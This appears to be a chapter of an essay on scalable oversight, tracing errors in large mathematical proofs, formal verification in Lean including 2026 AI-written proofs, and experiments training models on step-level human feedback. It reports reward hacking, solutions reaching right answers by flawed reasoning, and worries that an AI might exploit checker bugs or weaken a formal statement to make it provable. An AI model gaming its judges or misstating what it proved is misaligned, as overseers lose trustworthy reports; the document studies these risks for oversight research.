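A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite groups break down into simple groups, roughly as whole numbers break down into primes. The classification of finite simple groups is the theorem that every such group either belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) puts the original proof at about 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians.

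Mathematicians announced in 1983 that the proof of the classification of finite simple groups was complete, as *A Dumb Group Theory Question* (2018) recounts, but one case was unfinished. That case, the "quasithin" groups, rested on a large manuscript by Geoff Mason, who had announced the result in about 1980 and never published it. Aschbacher (1998) explains in *Quasithin Groups* that nobody realised for years that parts were missing, because only a few people had a copy and Mason had sent it out slowly, a section at a time. Aschbacher himself had written a continuation that assumed Mason's results, and he admitted he had read the manuscript only superficially.

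Aschbacher and Stephen Smith then settled the case in two volumes published in 2004. According to *The Classification*, these run to 1,200 pages and turned up no new groups. It also quotes someone who worried about a different kind of mistake, that an author who didn't expect a particular group to exist might have "disproved" it even though it was real.

The quasithin gap could arise without anyone misjudging a step. A hundred people could each do their own part well while no one made sure that all the parts existed, which is a failure of assumption 5, not assumption 2. The proof also had ordinary errors. In a 2004 article, excerpted in the University of St Andrews' *Classification of the Finite Simple Groups*, Aschbacher wrote that mathematicians had found other gaps over the previous twenty years and had closed most of them quickly.

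They had not found all the problems. In October 2026 Axiom, a company that develops AI for mathematics, finished translating the whole proof into a form that a computer can check. Most of the problems this exposed were small, such as misprints or a forgotten condition, but 34 were serious enough for Axiom to list as noteworthy. The worst concerned the unbalanced group theorem, a key part of the classification. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the 1986 proof depended on an assertion to which Axiom found counterexamples. The theorem is still true, and Axiom proved it in a new way.

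Thirty-four problems in 15,000 pages is about one every 440 pages. If a page contains about 20 steps, which is only a guess, that is one noteworthy problem in roughly 9,000 steps. This is close to the lowest error rate that Xing and colleagues report for people doing simple actions in good conditions, and it comes from experts whose work had been in print for decades. But the rate is still far too high, because by the compounding formula, a proof of 300,000 steps would almost never be free of such problems.

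### Referees who ran out of energy

The Kepler conjecture, from 1611, is that no arrangement of equal balls fills a larger share of space than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, which he completed with Samuel Ferguson's help. It consisted of about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computer programs and data.

The *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, appointed twelve referees to check the proof. After four years their head, Gábor Fejes Tóth, reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations. Robert MacPherson, an editor of the journal, told Hales that the referees would not be able to certify the proof later either, because they had no energy left for the problem. The journal still published a shortened version in 2005.

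The referees' 99% deserves some suspicion because it was an overall impression of a proof they had not finished checking. It was closer to the pathologists' overall ratings than to a verdict on every step. Hales started a project in 2003 to have a computer check the entire argument, and when the team finished in 2014, the check confirmed that the referees were right. During the project, the team also reorganised the proof and published a list of errors in the original. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) says the work took about 20 work-years and the resulting proof was about 500,000 lines long.

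The referees could have checked any single calculation, but there were too many to check them all. Plans that require people to judge every step of a large tree will have the same problem, which is one reason to prefer debate.

### An error that its readers studied for years

Vladimir Voevodsky, who won a Fields Medal in 2002, described two of his own mistakes in *The Origins and Motivations of Univalent Foundations* (2014). The first was in an important paper. From 1993 onwards, several groups of mathematicians studied the paper in seminars and used it in their own work without noticing anything wrong. In 1999 and 2000, Voevodsky lectured on it while another mathematician, Pierre Deligne, took notes and checked every step. Voevodsky discovered only then that the proof of a key lemma was mistaken and that the lemma could not be saved as stated. A weaker and more complicated lemma was enough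 for every application, and the corrected argument appeared in 2006.

The second mistake was in a theorem about describing shapes algebraically, which Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov published around 1990. In 1998 Carlos Simpson released an argument that the theorem could not be true, but he couldn't say which step of their proof was wrong, so it was unclear whether the mistake was in the proof or in his counterexample. Voevodsky remained sure until the autumn of 2013 that the proof was correct.

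For fifteen years, this proof was much like an obfuscated argument, although nobody had designed it to mislead. Simpson had good reason to reject the conclusion but could not point to the flaw. A debate judge who ruled against any critic who couldn't locate the flaw would have ruled against him.

Voevodsky blamed a general habit among mathematicians, who he thought hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if they trust its author and it looks like arguments they know to be correct. Readers could have checked each step, but they relied on Voevodsky's reputation instead.

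### Do mathematicians agree about short proofs?

Length can't be the whole explanation, because mathematicians also disagree about proofs that fit on a page. In *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos, Weber and Alcock (2013) showed 109 research mathematicians a short undergraduate calculus argument for the formula for the integral of 1/*x*. About 27% judged it a valid proof and 73% invalid. Two people picked at random from such a group would disagree about 39% of the time (2 × 0.27 × 0.73).

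The mathematicians disagreed about whether the author could exchange a limit and an integral without justifying it. Inglis and colleagues then told those who had accepted the proof about the objection. Most did not change their minds. They thought a proof at this level could omit the justification, so they had not simply overlooked the gap. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the proof.

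One argument isn't enough to establish how often mathematicians disagree in general. But it shows that "is this step valid?" may have no single answer even in mathematics, because the answer depends on how much an author may leave to the reader, which the question doesn't specify. A majority vote would favour whichever standard is more common, and an AI system wouldn't learn why from the result.

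In *How Mathematicians Determine if an Argument Is a Valid Proof*, Weber (2008) watched eight mathematicians read purported proofs and then interviewed them. Instead of deriving a step from the previous ones, they sometimes reasoned informally, or tried an example or two and accepted the step if it held. They also read differently depending on whether they thought the author was a student or a mathematician, which fits Voevodsky's complaint.

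Trying examples is sensible because it saves time and catches many false statements. But an expert may then approve a step on evidence that its conclusion is true, even if it doesn't follow from the earlier steps. The programmers in *FindTheFlaws* had similar trouble when an argument reached the right verdict for the wrong reason.

### Writing proofs so that errors show

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport proposed a remedy in *How to Write a Proof* (1995). In an ordinary prose proof, readers must work out for themselves which earlier facts each sentence relies on. Lamport's structured proofs are trees of numbered steps. Each step states exactly what it claims, names the facts it uses, and is justified by either a short remark or a further list of numbered steps. The last step at every level shows that the steps before it are enough to prove the claim they support. Lamport advised expanding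 the proof until the lowest steps are obvious, and then expanding those steps once more.

That last step at each level recombines the earlier steps, and it exposes hidden assumptions. In the bus example, someone writing a structured proof would have to derive "fares bring in £3 million a year" from 6,000 trips, 250 days and a £2 fare. The £3 million figure follows only if every passenger pays, so the writer has to state that assumption, and someone may then remember the free passes.

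Lamport recalls trying to explain to students a half-page textbook proof of the Schröder–Bernstein theorem, a basic result about comparing the sizes of infinite sets. He had written five pages before he realised that the proof was wrong. Twenty years later he went back to the book for an example of a convincing false proof, but could find nothing wrong with it however often he read it. When he started rewriting it as a structured proof, he found the error again within minutes.

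He and Martín Abadi also rewrote the proofs for a paper of their own. The original proofs had satisfied them both, but almost every one had serious mistakes, although all the theorems were correct. In their next collaboration, they repeatedly sketched a proof on the blackboard that would have made a convincing paper, tried to write it out in steps, and discovered that the claim was false.

This is Lamport's own account of a method he invented, and he did not compare structured and ordinary proofs in a controlled test. It is still some of the best evidence for decomposition, because he missed an error in the prose and found it in the steps, with the same knowledge both times. But Lamport split the proof himself and had to understand all of it to write the steps, so his success doesn't show that a stranger who saw only one step would have caught the mistake.

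### Why were so many of the theorems true anyway?

The classification of finite simple groups is true despite the quasithin gap and the faulty 1986 proof. Kepler's conjecture is true, and Voevodsky's first paper needed only a weaker lemma. Lamport and Abadi's first set of theorems were also correct. If one bad step is enough to invalidate an argument, it looks like remarkable luck that all these results held up.

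Some of it is just the way people read and write. Han (2026), in *AI Writes Nearly a Million Lines of Code*, a Chinese newspaper report on an earlier effort to formalise parts of the classification, notes that readers often skip over or correct misprints without noticing. Such errors don't affect the reasoning that the reader takes away.

Mathematicians also usually have reasons to believe a theorem before they prove it, such as having tried cases or seen it fit with neighbouring results. After publication, other people use it. Group theorists have relied on the classification since about 1980 to solve nearly all of the major problems then open in their field, and a missing group might have caused a contradiction somewhere. Famous theorems get more of this attention, and mathematicians work harder to repair their proofs, so the famous cases probably make flawed proofs look safer than they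 are.

The conjecture on Lamport's blackboard lacked that support. It was new, and the proof sketch was most of the reason to believe it, so the claim failed when the proof did.

Some invented numbers make the difference clearer. Suppose every false theorem has a flaw in its proof, and so do 30% of true ones. If other evidence already makes a theorem 90% likely, then finding a flaw leaves the chance that it is true at

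(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 1) = 73%

If the theorem was only 10% likely to begin with, the same calculation gives 3%. So a flaw in the proof leaves little reason to believe the conclusion unless other evidence supports it, in which case the flaw should lower our confidence only slightly.

The weakest-link rule does not account for any of this. Anyone applying it strictly would have rejected the proof of the classification of finite simple groups from 1983 until October 2026. They would have been right about the argument, which did have holes. But the rule does harm if an overseer takes a rejected argument to mean that the conclusion is false, and trains an AI to avoid that conclusion. Mathematicians generally send a flawed proof back for repair, which is just as strict but loses fewer true results. Repair can be slow, though, as the 1,200 pages on quasithin groups show.

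An overseer can't count on the mathematicians' luck either. If an AI has learned to produce whatever its judges approve, its claims may be more like Lamport's conjectures than Kepler's, with no support apart from the argument in front of the judge.

Independent proofs help for the same reason independent evidence does. Solomon (2018), in *Afterword to the article "A brief history of the classification of the finite simple groups"*, describes several projects to prove the classification again by different routes. If all succeed, most of the classification will have two substantially different proofs.

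### Giving the steps to a computer

A proof assistant is software in which people or AI systems write definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check every inference. The most popular among mathematicians is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. Its users share a library, Mathlib, which Hales says contains nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 100,000 definitions.

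Lean's core is the kernel, a small program that applies a fixed set of logical rules. People can use any method or AI system to produce a proof, but Lean accepts it only if the kernel accepts every step. This applies the weakest-link rule without the usual risk that a tired human checker will reject a good step by mistake.

The formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups has far more steps than people could check. Han reports that formalising the Bender–Suzuki theorem, one of the theorems used in the classification, produced a network of 30,298 statements. The longest chain in it has 458 statements, each depending on the one before. The whole classification takes up 43.1 million lines of Lean and contains about 2 million definitions and theorems, according to Cureton, Ilin and colleagues in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. AI agents wrote the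 Lean code in 24 days.

The kernel is itself a program, so it can have bugs. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that people found very few serious ones for years, until AI models became good at looking for them in 2026. Some users began to worry that an AI asked for a difficult proof might exploit a bug instead of writing a valid proof. Breitner has not seen an AI try this unless somebody told it to.

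Lean's developers responded partly by repeating the check, and they took more care to make the repeated checks independent than most panels of judges can. Users can export a proof and run it through several checkers written by different people. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that it cannot accept a contradiction, provided that the set theory behind that proof is consistent. De Moura (2026) points out in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that the software used to build con-leche could still contain a bug. The developers therefore made a second version, con-ron, in Rust, because the same bug is very unlikely to exist in both sets of tools. The argument is slightly circular, because the official Lean kernel checked the proof about con-leche.

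For claims that can be stated in Lean, assumptions 2 and 3 are close to being satisfied, because a computer replaces the people checking the leaves, not because those people become more reliable. In the bus report, a computer can confirm that 6,000 × 250 × 2 is 3 million, but nobody knows how to state in Lean what it means for a survey to support a forecast.

### A correct proof of something else

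People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, that no three positive whole numbers satisfy *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> = *c*<sup>*n*</sup> when *n* is greater than 2. An obvious way to write this in Lean is to make *a*, *b* and *c* natural numbers. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version is false.

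A mistake that makes the statement false is harmless, because Lean will never accept a proof of a false statement. The dangerous mistakes produce a true statement that is easier to prove than the intended one. If someone defined "simple group" so badly that nothing met the definition, Lean would accept a proof that every simple group is on the list.

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI, about 45% of them with some Lean code. In one of these papers, OpenAI claims to have proved Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, in full generality. Buzzard reports that the main theorem in the accompanying Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, so Lean had accepted a correct proof, but not of the conjecture. Of 290 results that came with code, around 38 had code that did not state the main theorem. OpenAI had not said otherwise, but a reader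 who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily have concluded that Lean had checked the proof of the conjecture.

In notes quoted in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), OpenAI warns that the papers were at different stages of verification and that some results without formal proofs "could have issues". Three of the papers had a sign error, and OpenAI has retracted them.

The statement of the classification relies on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, in a library that AI wrote. That is only about one line in 7,700 of the whole, so the computer has removed an enormous amount of human checking. But the remaining lines are hard to check, because the checker must know both Lean and the 26 exceptional groups. In November 2026, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those groups' definitions carefully. He thought the best evidence that the statement was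 right was that Axiom's system had proved it, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false and therefore unprovable. This reasoning works well for accidental errors, but less well if an AI gains something by making the statement easier to prove.

### The proofs of autumn 2026

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof working with Claude, the company's AI model. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes a four-page note and a body of Lean code. There was no paper to referee. The code was 17 million lines long, and *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions had come to more than 250,000 pages.

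The maintainers of Lean and its library certified the proof the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives their answers to four questions that Buzzard had published eight days earlier.

| Question | Answer for the Riemann hypothesis | What people still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Does the formal statement say what mathematicians mean? | Mathlib already contained a statement that experts had vetted | Those experts |
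| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof | Very little |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two independent tools compared its theorem with Mathlib's | The authors of the tools |
| Could a bug have let a false proof through? | Several independent checkers accepted the exported proof | The consistency of set theory, and that the checkers share no bug |

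The first row is the strongest part of the case. The statement was in the library before the proof, so neither Alpöge nor Claude had chosen its wording. To confirm the match, volunteers put the statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib and compared the proved theorem with it. The final checks ran on a copy of the proof that contained no executable code, in case something in the 17 million lines was designed to interfere with checking.

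Even the second row can take some effort. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem earlier in the year, his computer ran out of memory. He declined to comment on the proof until the company lent him a machine with enough memory to compile it.

On the day Alpöge's proof was posted, another mathematician, Ravi Vakil, posted a more traditional attempt, a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo. According to Torres, readers using AI models had reported problems in the draft within hours. Alpöge's proof was easier to trust, even though it was much longer.

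An OpenAI model's disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture followed on 24 November, in a 57-page preprint (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*). Lean checked the proof. The conjecture concerns polytopes, which are flat-sided shapes in any number of dimensions. It said that the number of edges you must follow to get from one corner to any other is never more than some polynomial in the number of dimensions and sides. Kalai had led an open online collaboration on the problem in 2010 that could not settle it (Kalai, 2026, *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*).

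Huiberts, an expert, writes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that she had not looked at the proof but believed the result because it had a Lean certificate. Trying an example, as Weber's mathematicians did, would not have helped her. An AI told her that the smallest polytope in the construction has 10<sup>10<sup>19</sup></sup> dimensions.

When a computer checks a proof, it verifies only the theorem stated in the file. In December 2026 OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture with a space that has the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. The proof checker Lean accepted a proof that this one space is a counterexample. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) notes that the six accompanying papers go further than the Lean proof and claim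 there are infinitely many such spaces.

### Why does a conference want a video?

None of these checks requires anyone to understand the proof. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has made understanding a separate requirement for its 2027 meeting. Every submission must include a video in which an author explains the work.

The reason, according to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, is that AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important problems without understanding the problems or why anyone cares about them. Such authors probably couldn't answer basic questions after a talk, and the conference exists partly so that researchers can learn from each other. The organisers also expected a flood of papers and limited each author to five.

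STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require a human author to appear on screen for 20 to 30 minutes and explain the main ideas, the difficulties and how the proof overcomes them. AI may help with the slides but not give the talk. The video can't supply a missing proof or correct an error, so it is no substitute for checking the paper. But reviewers may reject a paper because of a poor talk, regardless of the paper's technical merits.

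A convincing talk is weak evidence that a proof is correct, as Lamport's blackboard sketches showed, but it is better evidence that someone knows what the theorem is supposed to mean. That person is well placed to notice if the formal statement means something else.

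## What happened when AI was trained on decomposed human feedback?

Human judgments of small steps can be used to check a finished piece of work or to train an AI. Training tolerates more errors, because a model that learns from thousands of labels can improve even if many of them are wrong. Researchers have tried training AI this way since 2018. The models in experiments before 2025 were far weaker than today's, so their scores are out of date, but the experiments still show what people contributed.

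### A tree without people (2018)

Christiano and colleagues tested iterated amplification on five small computing tasks. In one, a table sends each of 64 items to another item, and the task is to find where you end up after up to 63 moves. For 40 moves, the system splits the question into where the first 20 lead and where 20 more lead from there. It keeps halving the number, with one extra move whenever the number is odd, until it reaches single moves that it can look up in the table.

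A hand-written program split the questions, and every lookup returned the right answer, so assumptions 1, 2 and 5 held by design. The experiment did test whether a model's own mistakes would build up as it learned harder questions from its answers to easier ones. They built up slightly, because at each level the program and model together needed several right answers from the level below, which made them a little less accurate than the model alone was at that lower level. But the model learned all five tasks, almost as quickly as a model trained directly on the correct answers.

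Amplification also needed much less expert input. Direct training used tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification used the splitting program only 6,000 to 24,000 times per task. People could provide that many splits, though Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need far more.

### Summaries of summaries (2021)

Three years later, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, used human judges to train versions of GPT-3 to summarise whole books, mostly novels. A labeler took over 12 hours on average to read one book and another hour to write a summary, more than 50 times as long as a single judgment on a small task. Labelers could have summarised at most 2,000 books in the time needed for 100,000 such judgments.

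A program cut each book into about 200 passages of around 600 tokens. The model summarised each passage, then summarised those summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and repeated this until one summary covered the whole book. This usually took three levels of summaries.

At the bottom of the tree, labelers read a passage and the summaries of what came just before it, then wrote a summary or chose the better of two. Higher up, they read only summaries from lower levels. Wu and colleagues told them to judge each new summary against that text alone, not the book itself. They trained a reward model to predict the labelers' choices and trained the summariser on its scores.

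Wu and colleagues tested the model on 40 popular books from 2020, which it could not have seen in training. Two labelers read each book in full, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6 and over 15% received a 5. On average, the model's summaries were still much worse than the labelers' and often left out important details and read like lists of events.

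Whole-book summaries also scored significantly lower than the summaries at any single level of the tree, which Wu and colleagues attribute to errors accumulating from level to level. The instructions to labelers made this hard to prevent, because if a passage summary contained a mistake, a labeler one level up was still following them by approving a faithful summary of it. Wu and colleagues thought it might have helped to let labelers consult the book when the summaries were confusing or contradictory.

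Some mistakes came from lost context. In *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks a character for "their hand", and the rest of the chapter makes clear that this means a dance. The model had only the passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal. A labeler with the same short text could easily have approved this. Other information was lost because it was spread too thinly. Growing resentment may be a main theme of a book but appear only in dozens of small details, each too minor for a chapter summary.

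The program that split the story left nothing out, and anyone could confirm that before the work began. But it couldn't preserve connections between passages. So a fixed procedure can cover every part of a task and still lose important connections between the parts.

Judgments from the higher levels also helped less than Wu and colleagues had hoped. A model trained only on a book's opening passages and the first summary that combined them did about as well as one trained on every level. The largest model got noticeably worse when trained on more data from all levels. Part of the reason may be that labelers agreed with one another less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent. Wu and colleagues had no good explanation for the decline and could not rule out a bug.

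### Marking the first mistake (2022)

A model's solution to a math problem already comes in steps. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), labelers saw a grade-school problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake. A major mistake was a false statement, or a step that the model would have to undo to reach the right answer. Every step before the marked one counted as correct, and the marked step and all later ones counted as incorrect. This produced 9,856 labels for 1,560 solutions.

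A reward model learned to predict these labels. It could then choose the best of 96 solutions or supply rewards for further training. Uesato and colleagues compared it with one trained only on whether each solution reached the right final answer. They also had people check solutions with right final answers for flawed reasoning.

| How the model learned and chose answers | Wrong final answers | Flawed reasoning behind right answers |
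|---|---|---|
| Trained on final answers, majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitated human-written solutions, majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitated solutions, reward model trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitated solutions, reward model trained on human step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitated solutions, then trained further with the final-answer reward model, which also chose the answers | 12.7% | 3.4% |
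| Imitated solutions, then trained further with the step-label reward model, which also chose the answers | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The first two rows show the danger of rewarding only results. The two models gave nearly the same number of right answers, but the first reached them by bad reasoning almost twice as often. One of its solutions stated that "there are 2 days in a day" and still got the right number of face masks for two days.

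The human step labels made surprisingly little difference once there was any reward model. A reward model trained only on final answers agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a good step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. In other settings, bad behaviour can improve the result, as when manipulating users makes them report more satisfaction.

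### How noisy were the step labels?

Most people who applied to do the labeling failed the entry test, even though the problems were at grade-school level. Candidates had to find the first major mistake in at least three of four solutions, and 21 of 91 succeeded. The solutions were all chosen because three of the researchers agreed on where that mistake was. Uesato and colleagues later discarded the work of four of the 21, who disagreed too often with the others, which removed about a fifth of the training data.

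The remaining labelers agreed on the first wrong step 92% of the time. This figure is slightly too high because the researchers had used the same problems to decide which labelers to remove. For solutions with a right final answer, two raters agreed 87% of the time on whether all the reasoning was correct. Most of these solutions did have correct reasoning, so raters objecting at random at the same rates would have agreed about 80% of the time. After correcting for chance, the raters' agreement was only 0.34, where 1 is perfect agreement.

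For the model with the least flawed reasoning, at least one of the two raters objected to 6.8% of the solutions, but they never objected to the same one. The table's figure of 3.4% is the average of 6.8% and zero. We can't tell from this average whether the model still made mistakes that one rater missed or the raters raised false alarms.

The labels were most reliable when labelers already knew from a wrong final answer that there was a mistake to find. An overseer who can't check the final answer doesn't have that information.

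### Eight hundred thousand labels (2023)

*Let's Verify Step by Step* repeated the comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels. Human labelers marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to competition-style mathematics problems. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, became the standard set of human step labels. A step counted as neutral if it was correct, reasonable and easy to verify, and as positive if it also made progress.

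The resulting reward model estimated the probability that each step was correct, and the score for a whole solution was the product:

score = *p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p*<sub>*n*</sub>

A solution with ten steps, each rated 99%, gets a score of about 90%. If the rating of one step falls to 20%, the score falls to about 18%. This is a less strict version of the weakest-link rule and has the same bias against long solutions. The bias matters less here because the score is only used to rank solutions to the same problem.

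The system got 78.2% of 500 test problems right by choosing the highest-scoring solution to each. On recent exams in mathematics, physics and chemistry, the reward model trained on steps chose the right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for one trained on final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote.

Those two reward models had learned from different solutions, so the researchers also ran a smaller but fairer comparison using identical ones. Human labeling would have been too expensive, so the large reward model, trained to imitate human labelers, labeled the solutions instead. Models trained on its step labels did better than models trained on its verdicts on whole solutions, and both did better than models trained only on whether the final answer was correct.

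The human labels had some noise. Labelers qualified by matching the researchers' labels on at least 75% of test questions, and the researchers kept mixing in more test questions to catch people whose work got worse. But the labelers had an easier job than most overseers would. The researchers chose solutions that looked convincing but were wrong, so only 14% ended in a right answer and about a quarter of the labeled steps were bad. This made the job easier because people miss more errors when errors are rare. Labelers also knew the right answer, so they usually knew that a solution contained a mistake before they started looking.

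### Where the two papers disagree

Uesato and colleagues concluded that checking final answers is enough if you only want right answers. *Let's Verify Step by Step* found that labeling each step worked clearly better even for that purpose. It attributes the difference to scale, because its results suggest that a small number of step labels works about as well as a large number of final-answer labels.

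The papers also differ on which method needs less data. *Let's Verify Step by Step* describes the earlier study, by Uesato and colleagues, as using step labels to match final-answer training with less data. Uesato and colleagues had reported that final-answer training needed less. In their comparison, a final answer took one to four tokens of human input per problem, while a written solution took hundreds.

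The disagreement is only about final answers. Both papers found that checking answers alone gives credit to solutions with bad reasoning.

### Letting the model finish the solution

*Let's Verify Step by Step* used people to label steps because its researchers saw no simple way to automate the work. Within a year, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) described one in *Math-Shepherd*. A model continues the solution several times from the step being labeled, and the step counts as good if any continuation reaches the known right answer. This removed the need for human step labels, which were expensive.

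It makes mistakes in both directions. Suppose a bad step still leads to the right answer in a fraction *q* of continuations, perhaps because the model quietly corrects itself. With *N* continuations,

P(bad step counts as good) = 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*N*</sup>

If *q* is 10%, four continuations approve the bad step 34% of the time and eight approve it 57% of the time. But using fewer continuations makes it more likely that a good step will be rejected. In a hard problem, the model might succeed only 30% of the time from a good step. Four continuations would then reject that step 24% of the time, and eight would reject it 6% of the time.

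Wang and colleagues compared the automatic labels with 160 steps they had labeled by hand. Accuracy reached 86% with four continuations and fell as they added more. Despite these errors, a reward model trained on the automatic labels chose better answers than one trained on PRM800K. Wang and colleagues attribute this to having four times as much data and to labeling solutions like those the reward model would have to judge, whereas PRM800K covered solutions by a version of GPT-4.

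### Better at finding errors, no better at choosing answers

A comparison from Alibaba's Qwen team complicates this success. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained similar reward models on labels from people, from an AI judge that criticised each step, and from continuations. They first tested whether each model could find the first wrong step in a solution or say that there was none. The score combined accuracy on flawed and sound solutions. They then had each model choose the best of eight solutions, and counted the choice as a success if its final answer was right.

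| Source of the step labels | Labeled solutions | Finding the first error (out of 100) | Right answers when choosing from eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| AI judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |

The model trained on human labels was the best at finding errors, even though it had the least training data. It was the worst at choosing answers, but the differences in the last column are small. A simple majority vote among the eight solutions scored 66.2%, higher than any of the three models.

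Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step, which were common on hard problems. A good judge of steps rejects these solutions and so loses their right answers. On a set of such solutions, a model trained on the human labels found the error 38% of the time on average, while one trained on the *Math-Shepherd* labels found it 4% of the time. Several other published reward models gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions, which suggests that they had largely gone back to judging the answer.

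Given the results in the last column, a developer who wants right answers could reasonably stop paying for human labels, but an overseer who needs to know whether the reasoning is sound would lose a lot without them.

But a reward model trained without any human step labels soon did better at finding errors than the one trained on them. Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions for which the AI judge and the continuations agreed on where the first error was. A reward model of the same size trained on these solutions scored 73.5 on finding errors. OpenAI's o1-mini, used directly as a judge, scored 87.9. These scores compare AI systems, so they don't show that o1-mini was more accurate than the people who labeled PRM800K.

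### Why did developers move away from step labels?

The Chinese company DeepSeek made the best-documented decision about step rewards. It trained its reasoning model R1-Zero, released in January 2025, without them, although several of the *Math-Shepherd* researchers worked there. Instead, fixed rules checked whether the final answer was right and the output had the required format.

*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how several AI projects developed, lists DeepSeek's reasons for dropping rewards for individual steps early on. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a step and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. DeepSeek also believed that using a model to score steps "inevitably leads to reward hacking", meaning that the AI in training learns to exploit the scorer's mistakes, and that retraining the scorer would add work. *DeepSeek-R1*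 (2025), the company's own report, describes this kind of exploitation with a reward model that scored helpfulness rather than steps. As the helpfulness scores rose, the AI's performance on complex reasoning could get worse.

So researchers had more than one reason. Wang and colleagues turned to automatic labels because of cost, and *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) still gives cost as the reason for avoiding human labels. Noise in human labels is a weaker explanation, because the automatic labels were often noisier. DeepSeek's objections apply to any learned judge of steps, whether people or programs supplied the labels. The difficulty of defining and judging steps also bears directly on assumptions 1 and 2.

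Step-by-step checking continued with less human involvement. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains systems that answer questions by searching documents. An AI model labeled every step, and the researchers checked 50 sequences by hand, agreeing with 84% of the labels. When they compared the labels with those of a more advanced AI model, agreement beyond chance was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer, 0.52 for searches and only 0.12 for reasoning steps. Judging whether a thought adds "new useful information" was largely subjective. Reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the comparison, but they most resemble the leaves of an argument.

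Other researchers check steps with software, which can't be persuaded. *LeanPRM* (2026) trains a judge of proofs written in ordinary language, using step labels from the proof checker Lean. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that any trained judge of steps can still be gamed, and instead uses fixed checks that a program can run. When an AI takes actions in the world, though, it is often unclear whether a single action was correct, so developers have to estimate this from the eventual outcome.

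When a task has no answer to check, developers can use rubrics. In the checklist studies described earlier, an AI usually both wrote and answered the small questions. The judgment is still decomposed, but people now design the method and audit samples. None of these papers reports how much step-by-step human judgment goes into the leading closed models of late 2026, so they don't establish that developers have abandoned it.

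### Who had the answer key?

Most of these experiments measured success by whether a model improved. The reply to the critics also requires that people's verdicts on small steps produce a result we can trust when nobody can check the whole.

The mathematics experiments could not test whether breaking a task into steps reduces the trust we must place in human judges, because the correct answers were already known. Uesato and colleagues gave labelers a reference solution, *Let's Verify Step by Step* gave them the final answer, and Wang and colleagues built their labels from final answers. When Uesato and colleagues used the step-label reward model to choose solutions, 14.1% of the chosen solutions had a wrong final answer and 3.5% of the rest had flawed reasoning, so about 17% were faulty. Most of these can be discarded by checking final answers against a key, but all of them would remain if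 nobody knew the answer.

A reward model's scores can help identify uncertain answers. When the same system skipped the 30% of problems with the lowest scores, its rate of wrong final answers fell from 14.1% to 2.7%. An overseer could use such a rule without knowing the answers, but the researchers needed the answer key to measure the remaining error rate.

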